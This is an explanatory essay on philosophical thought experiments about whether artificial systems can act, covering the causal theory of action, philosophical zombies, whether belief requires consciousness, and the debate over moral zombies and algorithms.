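# Thought experiments as tests of agency in artificial systems

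## What separates acting from behaving, and how can an imagined case test for it?

Philosophers use thought experiments, imagined cases whose details the author stipulates, to find out what a concept requires. In thought experiments about agency, the capacity to act, the author describes something that behaves much as an agent would but lacks a feature that ordinary human agents have, such as conscious experience. The reader then judges whether it still acts. Some cases are entirely invented, such as the philosophical zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Others start from real examples, such as patients with damage to the visual cortex who respond correctly to things they deny seeing (blindsight), or drivers who get home with little memory of the turns. The same cases now appear in arguments about artificial systems, because robots and software do much that looks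 like acting, and people disagree about whether any of it is acting.

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), describes two camps on whether artificial systems can act. The believers include Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, a definition broad enough to include a thermostat. The sceptics treat "the AI did it" as only a manner of speaking, like saying that a volcano destroyed a village. Wong complains that hardly anyone has systematically examined whether an artificial system could act, or how.

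### Doing something and having it happen

Wong distinguishes what a person does from what merely happens to her by comparing pairs of similar movements. A woman may raise her hand to greet a friend, or her hand may go up because of a magnetic pulse to her brain (transcranial magnetic stimulation). She may kick a ball, or her leg may kick because a doctor has tapped the tendon below her kneecap. Wong draws the same distinction in thinking. A person can reason her way to the solution of a problem, or the solution can come to her while her mind wanders.

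Behaviour here means anything an observer can see a system do, so all four bodily movements are behaviour. An action is behaviour that the system itself brings about and guides, so only the greeting and the deliberate kick are actions. Agency is the capacity to perform actions, though some sources use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* uses it for the exercise of that capacity, and notes that in a very broad sense any two things that affect each other "act" on each other, which puts agency virtually everywhere. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper co-authored by the philosopher Peter Railton, defines agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. That definition is sensible for engineers, but it helps only someone who already knows what acting is.

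Whenever I raise my arm, it goes up. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains of the raising once we subtract this upward movement. On the common reading, the remainder is whatever makes a movement an action, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* notes that this reading is contested.

The most widely accepted answer is the standard causal theory of intentional action, which goes back to Donald Davidson's work of 1963. An intentional action is, roughly, one done for a reason. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus can give him one. This desire and belief justify the trip from Larry's point of view, and they also cause it. Davidson insisted on the cause because Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. That desire and belief would justify the trip just as well, but they are not why he went if they did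 not cause him to go. Later causal theorists added intentions, because someone who wants clean teeth and believes a dentist can clean them still won't go until she intends to. So, on this theory, an event is an intentional action if and only if the right mental states (beliefs, desires, intentions) cause it in the right way. Unintentional actions are by-products of intentional ones. If I flip a switch on purpose and thereby alert a burglar, alerting him is also something I do, though I didn't mean to.

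The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber. He is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand slackens. His desire and belief cause the movement, yet he has not let go intentionally, or acted at all. Harry Frankfurt responded by looking at what happens during a movement instead of what precedes it, and held that an agent guides the movement as it unfolds. Other philosophers require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. A man who let go on purpose would move his fingers differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, but the unnerved climber would not. None of these proposals has settled the question, and some philosophers reject the causal approach outright. They treat the agent herself as an irreducible cause, explain actions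 by their goals, or follow Elizabeth Anscombe in taking a special practical knowledge of what one is doing as the mark of action.

### Is this an action, and can this thing act at all?

The hand and the knee belong to a person, and no one doubts that a person is an agent, so these examples are a poor guide to machines. Wong explains why by separating two problems. The problem of action is whether a given stretch of behaviour is an exercise of the system's agency or something that merely happens to it. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. If it cannot, none of its behaviour is action, so anyone who sorts a system's movements into actions and mere happenings has already assumed that it is an agent.

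Philosophers have mostly worked on the problem of action, since they have mostly written about healthy adult humans. O'Brien, in *Intentional agency*, likewise observes that her field puts more energy into intentional actions than into intentional agency. With infants, animals and machines, the first problem is whether they are agents at all. This problem can't be fully separated from the problem of action, because, as Wong concedes, nobody can call a creature an agent without some idea of which parts of its core repertoire would count as actions. Oddly, he also notes, people often feel surer that something is an agent than that any particular movement of it is an action.

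Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, draws a parallel distinction between having moral agency and exercising it. Moral agency here is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be responsible for what one does. Several philosophers already hold that a person can do something praiseworthy without being conscious of her reasons. Their view concerns how a conscious person exercises moral agency on one occasion, so it leaves open whether something with no consciousness at all could be a moral agent.

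Wong's distinction is about which question to take first, and Semler's is about what a claim of the form "agency requires consciousness" means. Both limit what we can infer from evidence about human action. If some human action proceeds without feature F, then F need not be at work in every action. We need a further argument to conclude that something that never had F could act, because F might be needed to acquire or sustain the capacity to act even if it plays no part in a particular action.

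### Which consciousness, and how much agency?

Most of these thought experiments take away consciousness, a word with at least two meanings, which Block (1995) separated in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with seeing red or having a toothache. Block admits that he can't define this without circularity and that one can only offer synonyms and point to examples. He does define access consciousness, and Stoljar quotes the definition in *In Praise of Poise*. A state is access conscious if, in virtue of one's having it, a representation of its content is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block treats being poised as a disposition, so information can be access conscious while nobody is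 using it. Sentience is narrower than phenomenal consciousness because it covers only experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, and not neutral ones such as seeing a square.

Block compares confusing access consciousness with experience to a mistake made by seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence, who used one word for both temperature and heat. They ranked one source as hotter when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but the other as hotter when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time. A thought experiment about a robot can involve a similar confusion. Suppose an author takes away the robot's "consciousness" and readers agree that it no longer acts. If the author removed access, the verdict is unsurprising, because information that cannot reach reasoning or control cannot guide anything. Semler accepts that moral agency requires access consciousness,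 but her argument, like most of the interesting ones, is about experience.

"Agency" needs sorting too. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a three-level scheme that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, presented at a symposium in May 2026:

- Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour in interaction with an environment, with some adaptive autonomy.
- Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent represents the world and pursues outcomes it prefers. This is the level that the standard causal theory describes.
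- Rational agency adds reflection on one's own beliefs and desires and the ability to revise them in light of reasons. Adult humans are the clearest case.

Sebo advised asking about the specific capacities that matter for the question at hand, rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents. This advice also helps in reading thought experiments, since "the zombie is an agent" and "the zombie is not an agent" may both be defensible if one speaker means the first level and the other the third. Sebo also warned against holding machines to stricter standards than people, whose goals owe much to biology and upbringing. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, who spoke at the same event, took the stricter view that agency involves pursuing ends of one's own and that current AI systems fall short because others assign their goals.

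Even the lowest level of agency has rival definitions. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that a minimal agent adaptively regulates its coupling with its surroundings and maintains itself through metabolism. Bacteria meet this definition, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency points out, artificial systems do not. The definition therefore rules them out as even minimal agents without any appeal to minds.

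### Taking one feature away

The thought experiments share a method, which is to hold the behaviour fixed, remove one feature F, and judge whether agency remains. If it does, F is not necessary for agency, but if agency seems to disappear, F may be necessary. Davidson's climber example already follows this method. It keeps the desire, the belief and the loosening grip but removes the climber's guidance, and the loosening is then no longer an action.

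The claim that agency requires F means that nothing could have agency and lack F, so a single coherent case of an agent without F refutes it. A case in which agency seems to disappear when F is removed is only one instance in its favour. Removing F may also have removed something else, or some other feature might have been able to replace F.

Block illustrates the second possibility with a hydraulic computer, which needs water to run properly, while an electrical computer with the same organisation runs without any. So a feature can be indispensable in one kind of system without being necessary for the function in general. Similarly, if agency turns out to be possible without experience, it does not follow that experience does nothing in human beings.

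In one imagined case, a small wheeled robot is in a walled arena with a lamp at one end. Two light sensors control its motors, so that it turns towards the brighter side and swings back if someone nudges it off course. The experimenter records the motor commands from one successful run, disconnects the sensors and replays the recording. From the same starting point, with nobody interfering, the robot traces the same path to the lamp, but the sensors no longer guide it. Most people would probably say that the robot had some claim to be heading for the lamp on the first run, but was just a wind-up toy on the second. If so, guidance may be necessary for agency, at least at the minimal level.

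The case holds the two robots' behaviour fixed only for that one run. If the second robot were nudged, it would drive into the wall. Someone who thinks agency consists entirely in a rich enough pattern of behaviour can therefore accept the verdict without granting that anything inside the robot matters for its own sake. To test whether an inner feature matters in itself, the author has to hold fixed everything the system would do in any circumstances, including ones that never arise. Zombie cases stipulate this, which is part of their appeal and part of why they are hard to judge.

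Suppose the feature is phenomenal consciousness instead. Few people think a robot with two sensors and two motors has experiences, so we can ask whether it acts without having to imagine experience removed. At the minimal level, one might say it does, with some doubt about whether fixed wiring amounts to adaptive autonomy. At the intentional level, it seems not to act, since it has no obvious beliefs or intentions about the lamp. But the lack of beliefs and intentions would be enough to explain that answer, so a robot this simple can't show whether the lack of experience matters too.

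Semler therefore starts from the opposite end. She imagines a future in which philosophers join a team of computer scientists to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any sophisticated capacity except consciousness. She then asks whether the robot could have each of the capacities that moral agency requires. Her conclusion is a conceptual one about what such a robot could be, not whether anyone can build one. On her account, today's simple chatbots are not moral agents.

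A verdict on an actual machine needs an argument with two premises:

1. Agency, at a stated level, requires F.
2. This machine lacks F.

It follows that the machine is not an agent at that level. An imagined case can support only the first premise, that agency at that level requires F. The author can stipulate that an imagined machine lacks F, but someone has to check whether a real robot does, and how hard that is depends on F. Guidance is trivial to check by nudging the robot or tracing the wires from its sensors. The metabolism that Barandiaran and colleagues require is nearly as easy to check, because the robot does not build or repair its own body, so their argument depends mainly on the first premise. Beliefs are harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Daniel Dennett would attribute them wherever doing so supports successful predictions, while realists require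 the right internal states with the right contents. The same machine can therefore have beliefs on Dennett's view and lack them on the realist view. There is no agreed way to check for phenomenal consciousness.

Refuting the first premise removes one reason to deny that a machine is an agent, but it does not show that the machine is one. To show that, one must name features that are sufficient for agency and establish that the machine has them. Taking features away one at a time never proves that the remaining ones are sufficient.

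The method also takes from Wittgenstein's subtraction the assumption that agency has separable ingredients, so that one can be removed while the rest stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action lists several philosophers, including Anscombe, who think that any attempt to build action out of simpler components is bound to fail. If they are right, "the same behaviour minus F" may not describe a definite case, and a reader's confident verdict on it would be weak evidence.

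Wong warns that conceiving of an AI as possibly acting is not yet conceiving of how it could act. He grants that people can picture an AI acting and can even distinguish, within that picture, an active output that the system produces through learning from a passive one caused by a glitch in the circuit. But this distinction does not show that the learned output is active in any substantial sense. A washing machine that drains on schedule differs from one that floods the kitchen through a broken valve, yet nobody infers that the first one acts. People can imagine that an AI acts without specifying the mechanism, but Wong thinks an assessment of an actual system has to consider its mechanism as well as its behaviour.

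## Could a being without consciousness act?

Philosophers devised the zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that lacks only experience, to attack physicalism, the view that everything in the world, consciousness included, is physical. The zombie also looks like an ideal test of whether agency requires experience, but only the attack on physicalism requires an exact physical duplicate. A philosopher can therefore reject the zombie and still believe in agents without consciousness.

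### The argument against physicalism

Robert Kirk used zombies to argue against physicalism in two 1974 papers, and David Chalmers made the most systematic use of them in 1996. The first three steps below follow the simplest version of the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, and the last two connect it to physicalism.

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
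3. So zombies are possible.
4. If physicalism is true, the physical facts guarantee the facts about consciousness, and zombies are impossible.
5. So physicalism is false.

A story by Saul Kripke helps explain why physicalism seems to rule out zombies. God creates the entire physical universe, and we ask whether he has to do anything more for there to be consciousness. If he does, consciousness is something more than the physical facts. A physicalist must say that he doesn't, in which case there couldn't be a universe physically identical to ours but without experience.

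A scenario is "conceivable" here if nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone. Understanding the words is not enough to establish this. Someone can know what circles and ratios are without knowing that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is irrational, but a rational ratio is still impossible. Chalmers thinks zombies pass this test because he can find no contradiction in the description. He supports this with a case like one of Block's, in which tiny people disable your brain and take over its work, each using a phone to send and receive the signals of one neuron. It seems at least an open question whether the resulting system would have experiences. If it is, there is no obvious reason why replacing the tiny people with neurons would settle it.

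Physicalists have disputed both premises. Many grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, and they compare the case to water. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that water is H2O, yet on Kripke's view it could not have been anything else. Experience might likewise be a physical process even though reasoning alone doesn't reveal it.

Kirk himself changed his mind and now thinks that zombies are not even conceivable. He argues that if they were, a world in which experiences exist but affect nothing would be conceivable too. But people attend to their experiences, compare them and remember them, which he says they could not do if those experiences had no effects. Chalmers replies that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, and that this acquaintance does not require the experiences to cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy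 concludes that the arguments on both sides have become more sophisticated but not more persuasive.

It is easy to assume a verdict on agency here without arguing for it, even though none of this is about agency. In 1931 G. F. Stout, arguing against the idea that experience has no effects, described a world without experience in which human bodies would still have "gone through the motions" of building bridges, writing books and arguing about materialism. His phrase implies that nobody in that world would really be building or arguing, which may be right but needs a separate argument.

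### Physical, functional and behavioural duplicates

Anything that acts without experience, whatever it is made of, would be a counterexample to the claim that agency requires consciousness. A physicalist who thinks that a working human brain must produce experience has to reject zombies, but she can allow that a silicon robot might act and feel nothing. Someone else can accept that zombies are possible but deny that they act.

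The argument about agency also works without the step from "conceivable" to "possible" if the claim under test is about what the concept of agency requires. If the claim were instead that agency turns out to be a conscious process, as water turned out to be H2O, a merely conceivable exception would not refute it. Semler's claim is about the concept, as is the claim in Smithies's *The Mental Lives of Zombies* (2012), which asks whether a creature without consciousness could have beliefs and reason from them.

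The case therefore doesn't require a physical duplicate. A functional duplicate has inner states that play the same causal roles as a person's, whatever it is made of. Block's example is Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android, whose brain is silicon but whose states interact as ours do, at least at the level of commonsense psychology. A merely behavioural duplicate does what the person would do in every circumstance, by any means. It might look up each response in an impossibly large table that its makers filled in beforehand. Many physicalists accept that functional or behavioural duplicates might lack experience, so only physical duplicates that lack it would threaten their view.

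No AI system running on computer chips is a physical duplicate of a person. One could in principle be a functional duplicate, though how hard that would be depends on how finely we describe the functional roles. In commonsense psychology, perceptions lead to beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce action. An artificial system might fill those roles without resembling a brain in any detail. If the roles are those of individual neurons, only something like a simulation of the brain would fill them. Matching human behaviour is a weaker condition than functional duplication, but the match still has to hold in every circumstance. A chatbot that writes like a person matches human behaviour only in written conversation, and we can't tell from this whether its inner states play anything like the roles of ours.

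These differences limit what a verdict on the zombie could show about a machine. Suppose everyone agreed that the zombie acts. If it acts because of how its inner states are organised, then the android Data acts too. But the zombie also digests food and heals its wounds, so it meets Barandiaran and colleagues' metabolic definition of a minimal agent, which Data presumably does not. A philosopher who accepts that definition can consistently call the zombie an agent and Data a mere mechanism.

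### Beliefs, desires and intentions that nobody feels

Semler argues that a being without consciousness could act intentionally in the sense of the standard causal theory. She notes that drivers brake without being aware of every press of the pedal, but drivers are conscious, so the example can't prove her conclusion by itself. Her argument depends mostly on the claim that beliefs, desires and intentions need not be felt. To support that claim, she only has to show that some of them are not felt.

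Semler gives the example of Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country. There is nothing it is like for Kaitlyn to believe this, and she rarely thinks about it, but she relies on it when she packs her passport for a trip to Zurich. Semler also checks the most popular theories of belief, and none of them requires experience. Representationalists require inner representations of how things are, interpretationists such as Dennett require suitable patterns of behaviour, and functionalists require the right causal relations among inner states, sensory inputs and behaviour.

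Desire is harder, since wanting something often feels like something. On an account named after David Hume, which Semler calls popular, a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action, and no particular feeling is necessary. In her example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but she needn't feel any longing for it. She wants to write because she wants to share her knowledge, and that goal is too abstract to have much of a feel either. This chain of desires may end in a feeling of fulfilment, but Thea does not have that feeling while she is looking for the marker.

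On pleasure-based theories, by contrast, desiring something involves taking pleasure in getting it or in the prospect of getting it. Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire, because causes are distinct from their effects. But a desire could be distinct from the pleasure it causes and still require the capacity for pleasure. A poison is distinct from the illness it causes, but a substance that could never make anything ill would not be a poison. Similarly, a desire might be a state that tends to produce pleasure when it is satisfied, in which case a being incapable of pleasure would have no desires. Thea's marker doesn't settle the matter, because a pleasure theorist can say that she wants the marker only as a means to something she would enjoy. Semler's argument about desire is therefore convincing mainly to people who already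 prefer the Humean account.

Intentions are less of a problem for a being without consciousness. When Ambre raises her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but intending to raise it doesn't feel like anything, and she might not notice that she intends to. If having an intention is largely a matter of having a plan, as Michael Bratman holds, then it has more to do with working out means to an end than with feeling.

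The argument still has a gap, because Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious. Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland has no feel of its own, but it could depend on her being able to think consciously that Switzerland is a country. Semler's examples show that a conscious person can have mental states she doesn't feel. To show that a being with no experience at all can have mental states too, Semler needs the theories of belief and desire she surveys, and some of her opponents hold different theories.

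List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. He analyses free will as a combination of three conditions:

- Intentional agency is the ability to pursue goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or as rankings of such states.
- Alternative possibilities are different courses of action open to the agent. List assesses them at the level at which we describe agents, so two options can be open to someone even if the exact state of her neurons allows only one outcome.
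- Causal control means that the agent's intentional states make the difference to what she does. A committee member's intention to vote "yes" controls her arm if the arm would have stayed down without the intention and would also go up in similar circumstances with it.

None of these definitions includes experience. A zombie on the committee would have one inner state that represented the motion before it and another that ranked the outcomes, and its arm movements would depend on these states just as its human twin's do. List therefore gives the zombie as an example of a system that could have free will without consciousness, though he notes that Dennett disagrees about whether zombies are coherent. List also thinks a system could have consciousness without free will, since a passive "experience machine" might have experiences without choosing or controlling anything.

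List knows that he has defined his terms to allow this. Some philosophers think that intentional agency itself requires consciousness, and if they are right, his zombie fails the first condition. He prefers "thin" definitions, which build in as few assumptions as possible, so that theories of agency and consciousness remain separate. Such definitions let people who disagree about whether agents must be conscious at least agree on what they are disagreeing about, but they don't show that a concept of agency that requires consciousness is mistaken.

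### What experience contributes to action

Most people would say that the pain of a burn makes them snatch their hand from the stove. A zombie would snatch its hand away too, but without any pain causing it to. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that zombies are therefore impossible. If they were possible, experience would be an epiphenomenon, a by-product that affects nothing, even in creatures that have it. But he holds that experience is one of the causes of human action.

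Someone who thinks zombies are possible can still say that experience affects the body in our world, and that zombies belong to a different world where physical events happen without it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she must then deny that every physical event in our world has a physical explanation, and this denial conflicts with the evidence.

Müller's objection is much weaker against the idea of a nonconscious agent. Even if pain moves the human hand, something else could move the robot's, just as an electrical computer works without the water that Block's hydraulic computer needs. Writing about robots that Rodney Brooks built without any central model of the world, Müller concedes that there is no argument that intelligent action needs a conscious agent.

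A defender of the consciousness requirement might answer that experience is part of acting itself, not only a cause of it. According to Horgan and Tienson (2002), when you reach for an apple, you feel your arm as something you can move at will, and this feeling is part of what they call the experience of being an embodied agent. Without that experience, the defender says, only a moving arm is left. The case of the woman whose hand goes up because of a magnetic pulse doesn't clearly support this view. She presumably has no sense of doing anything, but she also lacks an intention and does not guide the movement, so the missing experience may not be why she fails to act.

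The experience of acting is not enough for bodily action. Horgan and Tienson imagine a being whose experiences exactly match yours but which may be a brain in a vat. Such a brain would have the full experience of picking up an apple and biting into it, even though it has no arm. To test whether the experience is necessary, we would need a case in which someone intends and guides a movement with no sense of making it.

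*The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (Dennett, 1995) objects to this kind of subtraction on the grounds that philosophers who claim to conceive of zombies never imagine them thoroughly enough. By definition a zombie behaves exactly as we do, so it must talk about its feelings and wonder why pain hurts so much. Dennett calls a zombie a "zimbo" if it can do this because it has states about its own states, such as beliefs about its beliefs. He says only a zimbo could pass a demanding Turing test, in which a judge asks questions to tell a machine from a person, because the judge can ask what it was like to answer the previous question. Zimboes would think they were conscious, and people who believe in zombies have to say that the zimboes would be wrong, even though neither they nor anyone else could ever discover the error.

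Dennett argues that people who believe zombies are possible must accept either that zimboes are conscious, in which case the idea of a zombie contradicts itself, or that "consciousness" names something unconnected with anything familiar. He compares removing consciousness from an otherwise intact mind to removing health from a body in which every organ still works perfectly. In his view, anyone who thinks they can imagine this is treating health as an extra part. The analogy explains Dennett's view better than it supports it. No one doubts that a body in perfect working order is healthy, but Chalmers does find it an open question whether a perfect functional duplicate has experiences, so he would not accept the comparison.

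His complaint about careless imagining is useful whatever one thinks of that view. A zimbo would avoid the dentist as anxiously as anyone, at least in its behaviour and inner processing. This contradicts a tempting idea he reports testing on his students, that zombies would pull their hands off hot stoves but wouldn't be upset by remembering or anticipating pain. Someone who judges that a zombie merely goes through the motions should check that she isn't picturing something stiff and vacant, because the zombie she has to judge changes its mind, keeps some promises reluctantly, and corrects its grip when the rope turns out to be sticky.

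If Dennett is right, nothing could match us functionally and lack consciousness, so zombies cannot serve as examples of nonconscious agents. But this is poor support for the claim that agency requires consciousness. On his view, a machine with our functional organisation would have beliefs and act on them, and it would also be conscious, for much the same reasons. He also leaves room for simpler agents that are not conscious. He sees no reason to believe that luna moths experience lust, yet a male moth that follows a scent to a mate is pursuing a goal in its environment, which is roughly what Sebo's minimal level of agency requires.

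### Can thoughts be about anything without experience?

Larry goes to the barber's because he believes Gus can cut his hair, and this belief explains his trip only because it is about Gus and haircuts. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a technical term that covers beliefs and hopes as well as intentions. If nothing in a zombie's head is about anything, zombie Larry has no belief about Gus, and his trip to the barber's is not an intentional action, even if it looks exactly like Larry's.

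Horgan and Tienson argue that experience and intentionality are much more closely connected than arguments like Semler's allow. They reject what they call separatism, the view that how a mental state feels is independent of what it is about. In an example they take from W. V. Quine, the thought that rabbits have tails differs from the thought that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets, though it is hard to find behaviour that fits one and not the other. The thinker can easily tell them apart, and Horgan and Tienson say this is because the two thoughts feel different. Similarly, they argue that hearing "visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about guests feels different from hearing it as a remark about going to see them, even if the sounds are identical.

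Horgan and Tienson then return to the being whose experiences exactly match yours. Suppose you and this twin both seem to see a picture hanging crooked. Even if the twin is a brain in a vat with no picture in front of it, its experience, like yours, would be accurate only if a crooked picture were there. Horgan and Tienson conclude that experience alone fixes a kind of intentionality. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, reply that this requires experiences and contents to vary together in a way that the arguments don't establish. They find too little reason to think that experience determines even what a person believes from perception, and they find reason to doubt that it determines the content of thoughts unconnected with perception.

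Even if Horgan and Tienson are right, they have shown only that experience is enough for one kind of intentionality, and a zombie might have another. Ruling that out requires the claim that all intentionality depends on experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* sets out a theory on which experiences constitute some intentional states and the rest bear some important relation to experiences. John Searle defended a version of this dependence in 1990. His connection principle holds that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness. Since a zombie has no consciousness, the principle implies that none of its states are about anything.

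Smithies agrees with Searle that zombies have no beliefs but thinks the connection principle is false. Psychologists explain speech by attributing to people an unconscious grasp of grammatical rules. Two speakers might produce the same sentences by following different rules, and neither could bring the rules to consciousness. Smithies also cites a visual illusion in which people misjudge the size of a coin by eye but open their fingers to the right width when they reach for it. An unconscious state represents the coin's true size and controls the hand. Such states are about something but aren't accessible to consciousness, and Smithies sees no reason why a zombie couldn't have them.

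Smithies has a different reason, based on rationality, for denying that zombies have beliefs. A belief can justify other beliefs, and can itself be reasonable or unreasonable. The unconscious representation that sets how wide the fingers open plays no such role. Smithies argues that only states suitably connected to consciousness can play it. Marasoiu (2016) sets out his argument in *Rationality, Consciousness and Cognition*: every state that plays a rational role is open to introspection, and every state open to introspection is either conscious or owes its identity to its relations to consciousness.

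Marasoiu finds the second of these claims innocuous because we count a belief as conscious if a person could bring it to mind in introspection. But this depends on what introspection is. A zombie that is a functional duplicate of a person can report its beliefs and revise them on reflection as well as the person can. If that is introspection, the zombie can introspect its states without any connection to experience, and the second claim is false. If introspection has to involve experience, the zombie cannot introspect, but then it is far from obvious that every state with a rational role must be open to introspection. This is Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness, and an argument that uses "introspection" for both will seem stronger than it is.

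### The theory of belief decides the verdict

In contrast to the theories that Semler surveys, Smithies holds that a belief is a disposition to make conscious judgments, and that how those judgments feel determines which belief it is. In a later book, which Malmgren discusses in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, he holds that a belief is nothing more than such a disposition. This account easily fits Kaitlyn, whose belief about Switzerland has no feel while she packs but would lead her to make a conscious judgment if someone asked her. Her zombie twin would say the same words without making any judgment.

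Smithies classifies the possible positions by how they connect consciousness with cognition. The last column below adds what each position implies about action, assuming that the standard causal theory is true and that desires and intentions relate to consciousness in the same way as beliefs.

| View | Could a functional duplicate lack experience? | Could it have beliefs without experience? | Could it act for reasons without experience? |
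|---|---|---|---|
| Functional roles make a state a belief, and experience is a separate matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs are dispositions to make conscious judgments | Yes | No | No |
| Consciousness is itself a matter of the role that states play in cognition | No | No, because it would be conscious | No, because it would be conscious |

Readers who agree on every detail of the zombie's body and behaviour can therefore disagree about whether it acts. A reader's confident verdict may show which of these views they hold without giving anyone else a reason to adopt it.

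The dispute may be only about the word "belief". Eric Schwitzgebel treats belief as a cluster of dispositions, including dispositions to behaviour and to conscious judgment. A zombie has only some of these, so on his account it is presumably indeterminate whether a zombie believes anything. Chalmers suggests subtracting experience from belief and calling the remainder "pseudobelief", which he thinks could explain most of what belief explains. He also recommends that philosophers ask what they want the concept of belief to do instead of what belief really is. Smithies accepts this recommendation and doesn't deny that the functional concept is useful, but he thinks it can't do everything because, in his view, the states that play a rational role can't be picked out without mentioning experience.

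There is a good case for using the functional concept of belief to explain action. Galen Strawson imagined creatures called Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather but have no disposition to behave in any way. On Smithies's account, they have beliefs, even though these play no part in producing behaviour. The account also implies that the states that produce all of a zombie's behaviour are not beliefs.

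A more ordinary case from Christopher Peacocke raises the same difficulty. An academic on a hiring committee sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones but consistently votes as if they were worse. Smithies suggests, as one possibility, that she may not believe foreign degrees are inferior, even though she behaves in many respects as if she did. Her fault would then be that her justified belief fails to influence her conduct. But to understand why she votes as she does, a colleague needs to know about the state that guides her vote, and her zombie twin would have that state too.

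On the standard causal theory, Larry's belief about Gus has to justify his trip as well as cause it. Zombie Larry has an inner state that causes the same trip in the same way. On a functional account of reasons, that state also justifies the trip, so he acts intentionally. On Smithies's account of rationality, he has nothing that could justify the trip, although he still pursues a goal and adjusts his route when the road is closed. Someone who accepts Smithies's account can call him an agent, but only at Sebo's minimal level.

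## Could such a being act for moral reasons?

Someone who thinks a zombie can act might still deny that it can act morally. Toddlers act, but as Semler points out, they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a being without feelings couldn't be a moral agent, however well it behaved.

Véliz's moral zombie is an imagined being that behaves just as human moral agents do but has no conscious experience. It gives to charity and protects vulnerable people, and it can also insult, betray and assault others. It feels no joy when it saves a life and no guilt when it takes one. Véliz focuses mainly on its lack of sentience because she thinks pleasure, pain and emotion matter more for moral agency than other experiences do.

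Véliz grants that we can conceive of such a being doing good and harm. This establishes very little, since hurricanes do harm too and nobody calls them agents. The question for ethics is whether we can conceive of the moral zombie *as a moral agent*, and she thinks that this idea is incoherent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
2. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
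3. A being that cannot act for moral reasons cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
4. A moral agent must be capable of moral responsibility.
5. A moral zombie feels nothing.
6. So a moral zombie is not a moral agent.

The zombie feels nothing by definition, so the argument depends on the steps from feeling to responsibility. Véliz says that for a machine that has never felt the warmth of the sun or the sharpness of a knife, "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Nothing on the list would matter to the machine, and she thinks a moral reason has to matter to whoever acts on it. On this view, if a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy groceries, her struggle with the bags is an instruction to the robot rather than a moral reason.

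Véliz relies on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly to connect reasons with responsibility. Arpaly holds that someone deserves praise for doing the right thing only if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would reject the claim that moral agents must be capable of responsibility. They count anything that is the source of a morally good or evil action as a moral agent, and treat responsibility, which requires the right intentional states, as a separate question. Véliz replies that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating her as a proper target of praise and blame. This looks partly like a dispute about a label, since Floridi and Sanders can keep their broad category, though we could not use it to decide whom to blame.

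Véliz gives two explanations of why the woman's groceries don't give the robot a reason to help her, and they need separate answers. The first is that the robot has no desires, so it can't want to relieve her arms. The second is that it has no idea what aching arms feel like, so it doesn't understand what is bad about her situation. Véliz makes a similar point about a moral zombie that is standing on someone's foot. The zombie steps off when the person complains of the pain, but Véliz finds it unclear whether a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to the reason the person gave. She doesn't require it to have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour if they have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like.

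### From the moral zombie to the algorithm

Véliz calls algorithms (a word she uses more or less interchangeably with "robots" and "AI") a kind of functional moral zombie. They help decide who gets hired, sacked or jailed, as people do, but in her view they feel nothing. That premise may assume part of what she wants to prove. She admits that the resemblance is partial, since an algorithm that selects job candidates can't develop a passion for French comedies.

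Much of her evidence concerns things that algorithms can't do. Some for-profit colleges in the United States sell expensive, nearly worthless degrees and use algorithms to find people in poor areas who have clicked on ads for payday loans. The algorithm doesn't wonder whether preying on these people is wrong, and it can't quit for a more ethical job. Similarly, a killer robot can't think about the consequences of its work and become a pacifist.

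But these are failures of behaviour, and the moral zombie has none of them. It would resign from the college and write a letter explaining why. The examples may show that the algorithms of 2021 fell well short of being moral zombies, but they can't show that a lack of feeling is what disqualifies them. Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. Chatbots now change their answers when users give them reasons, so she would have to add that they are not responding to the reasons as reasons.

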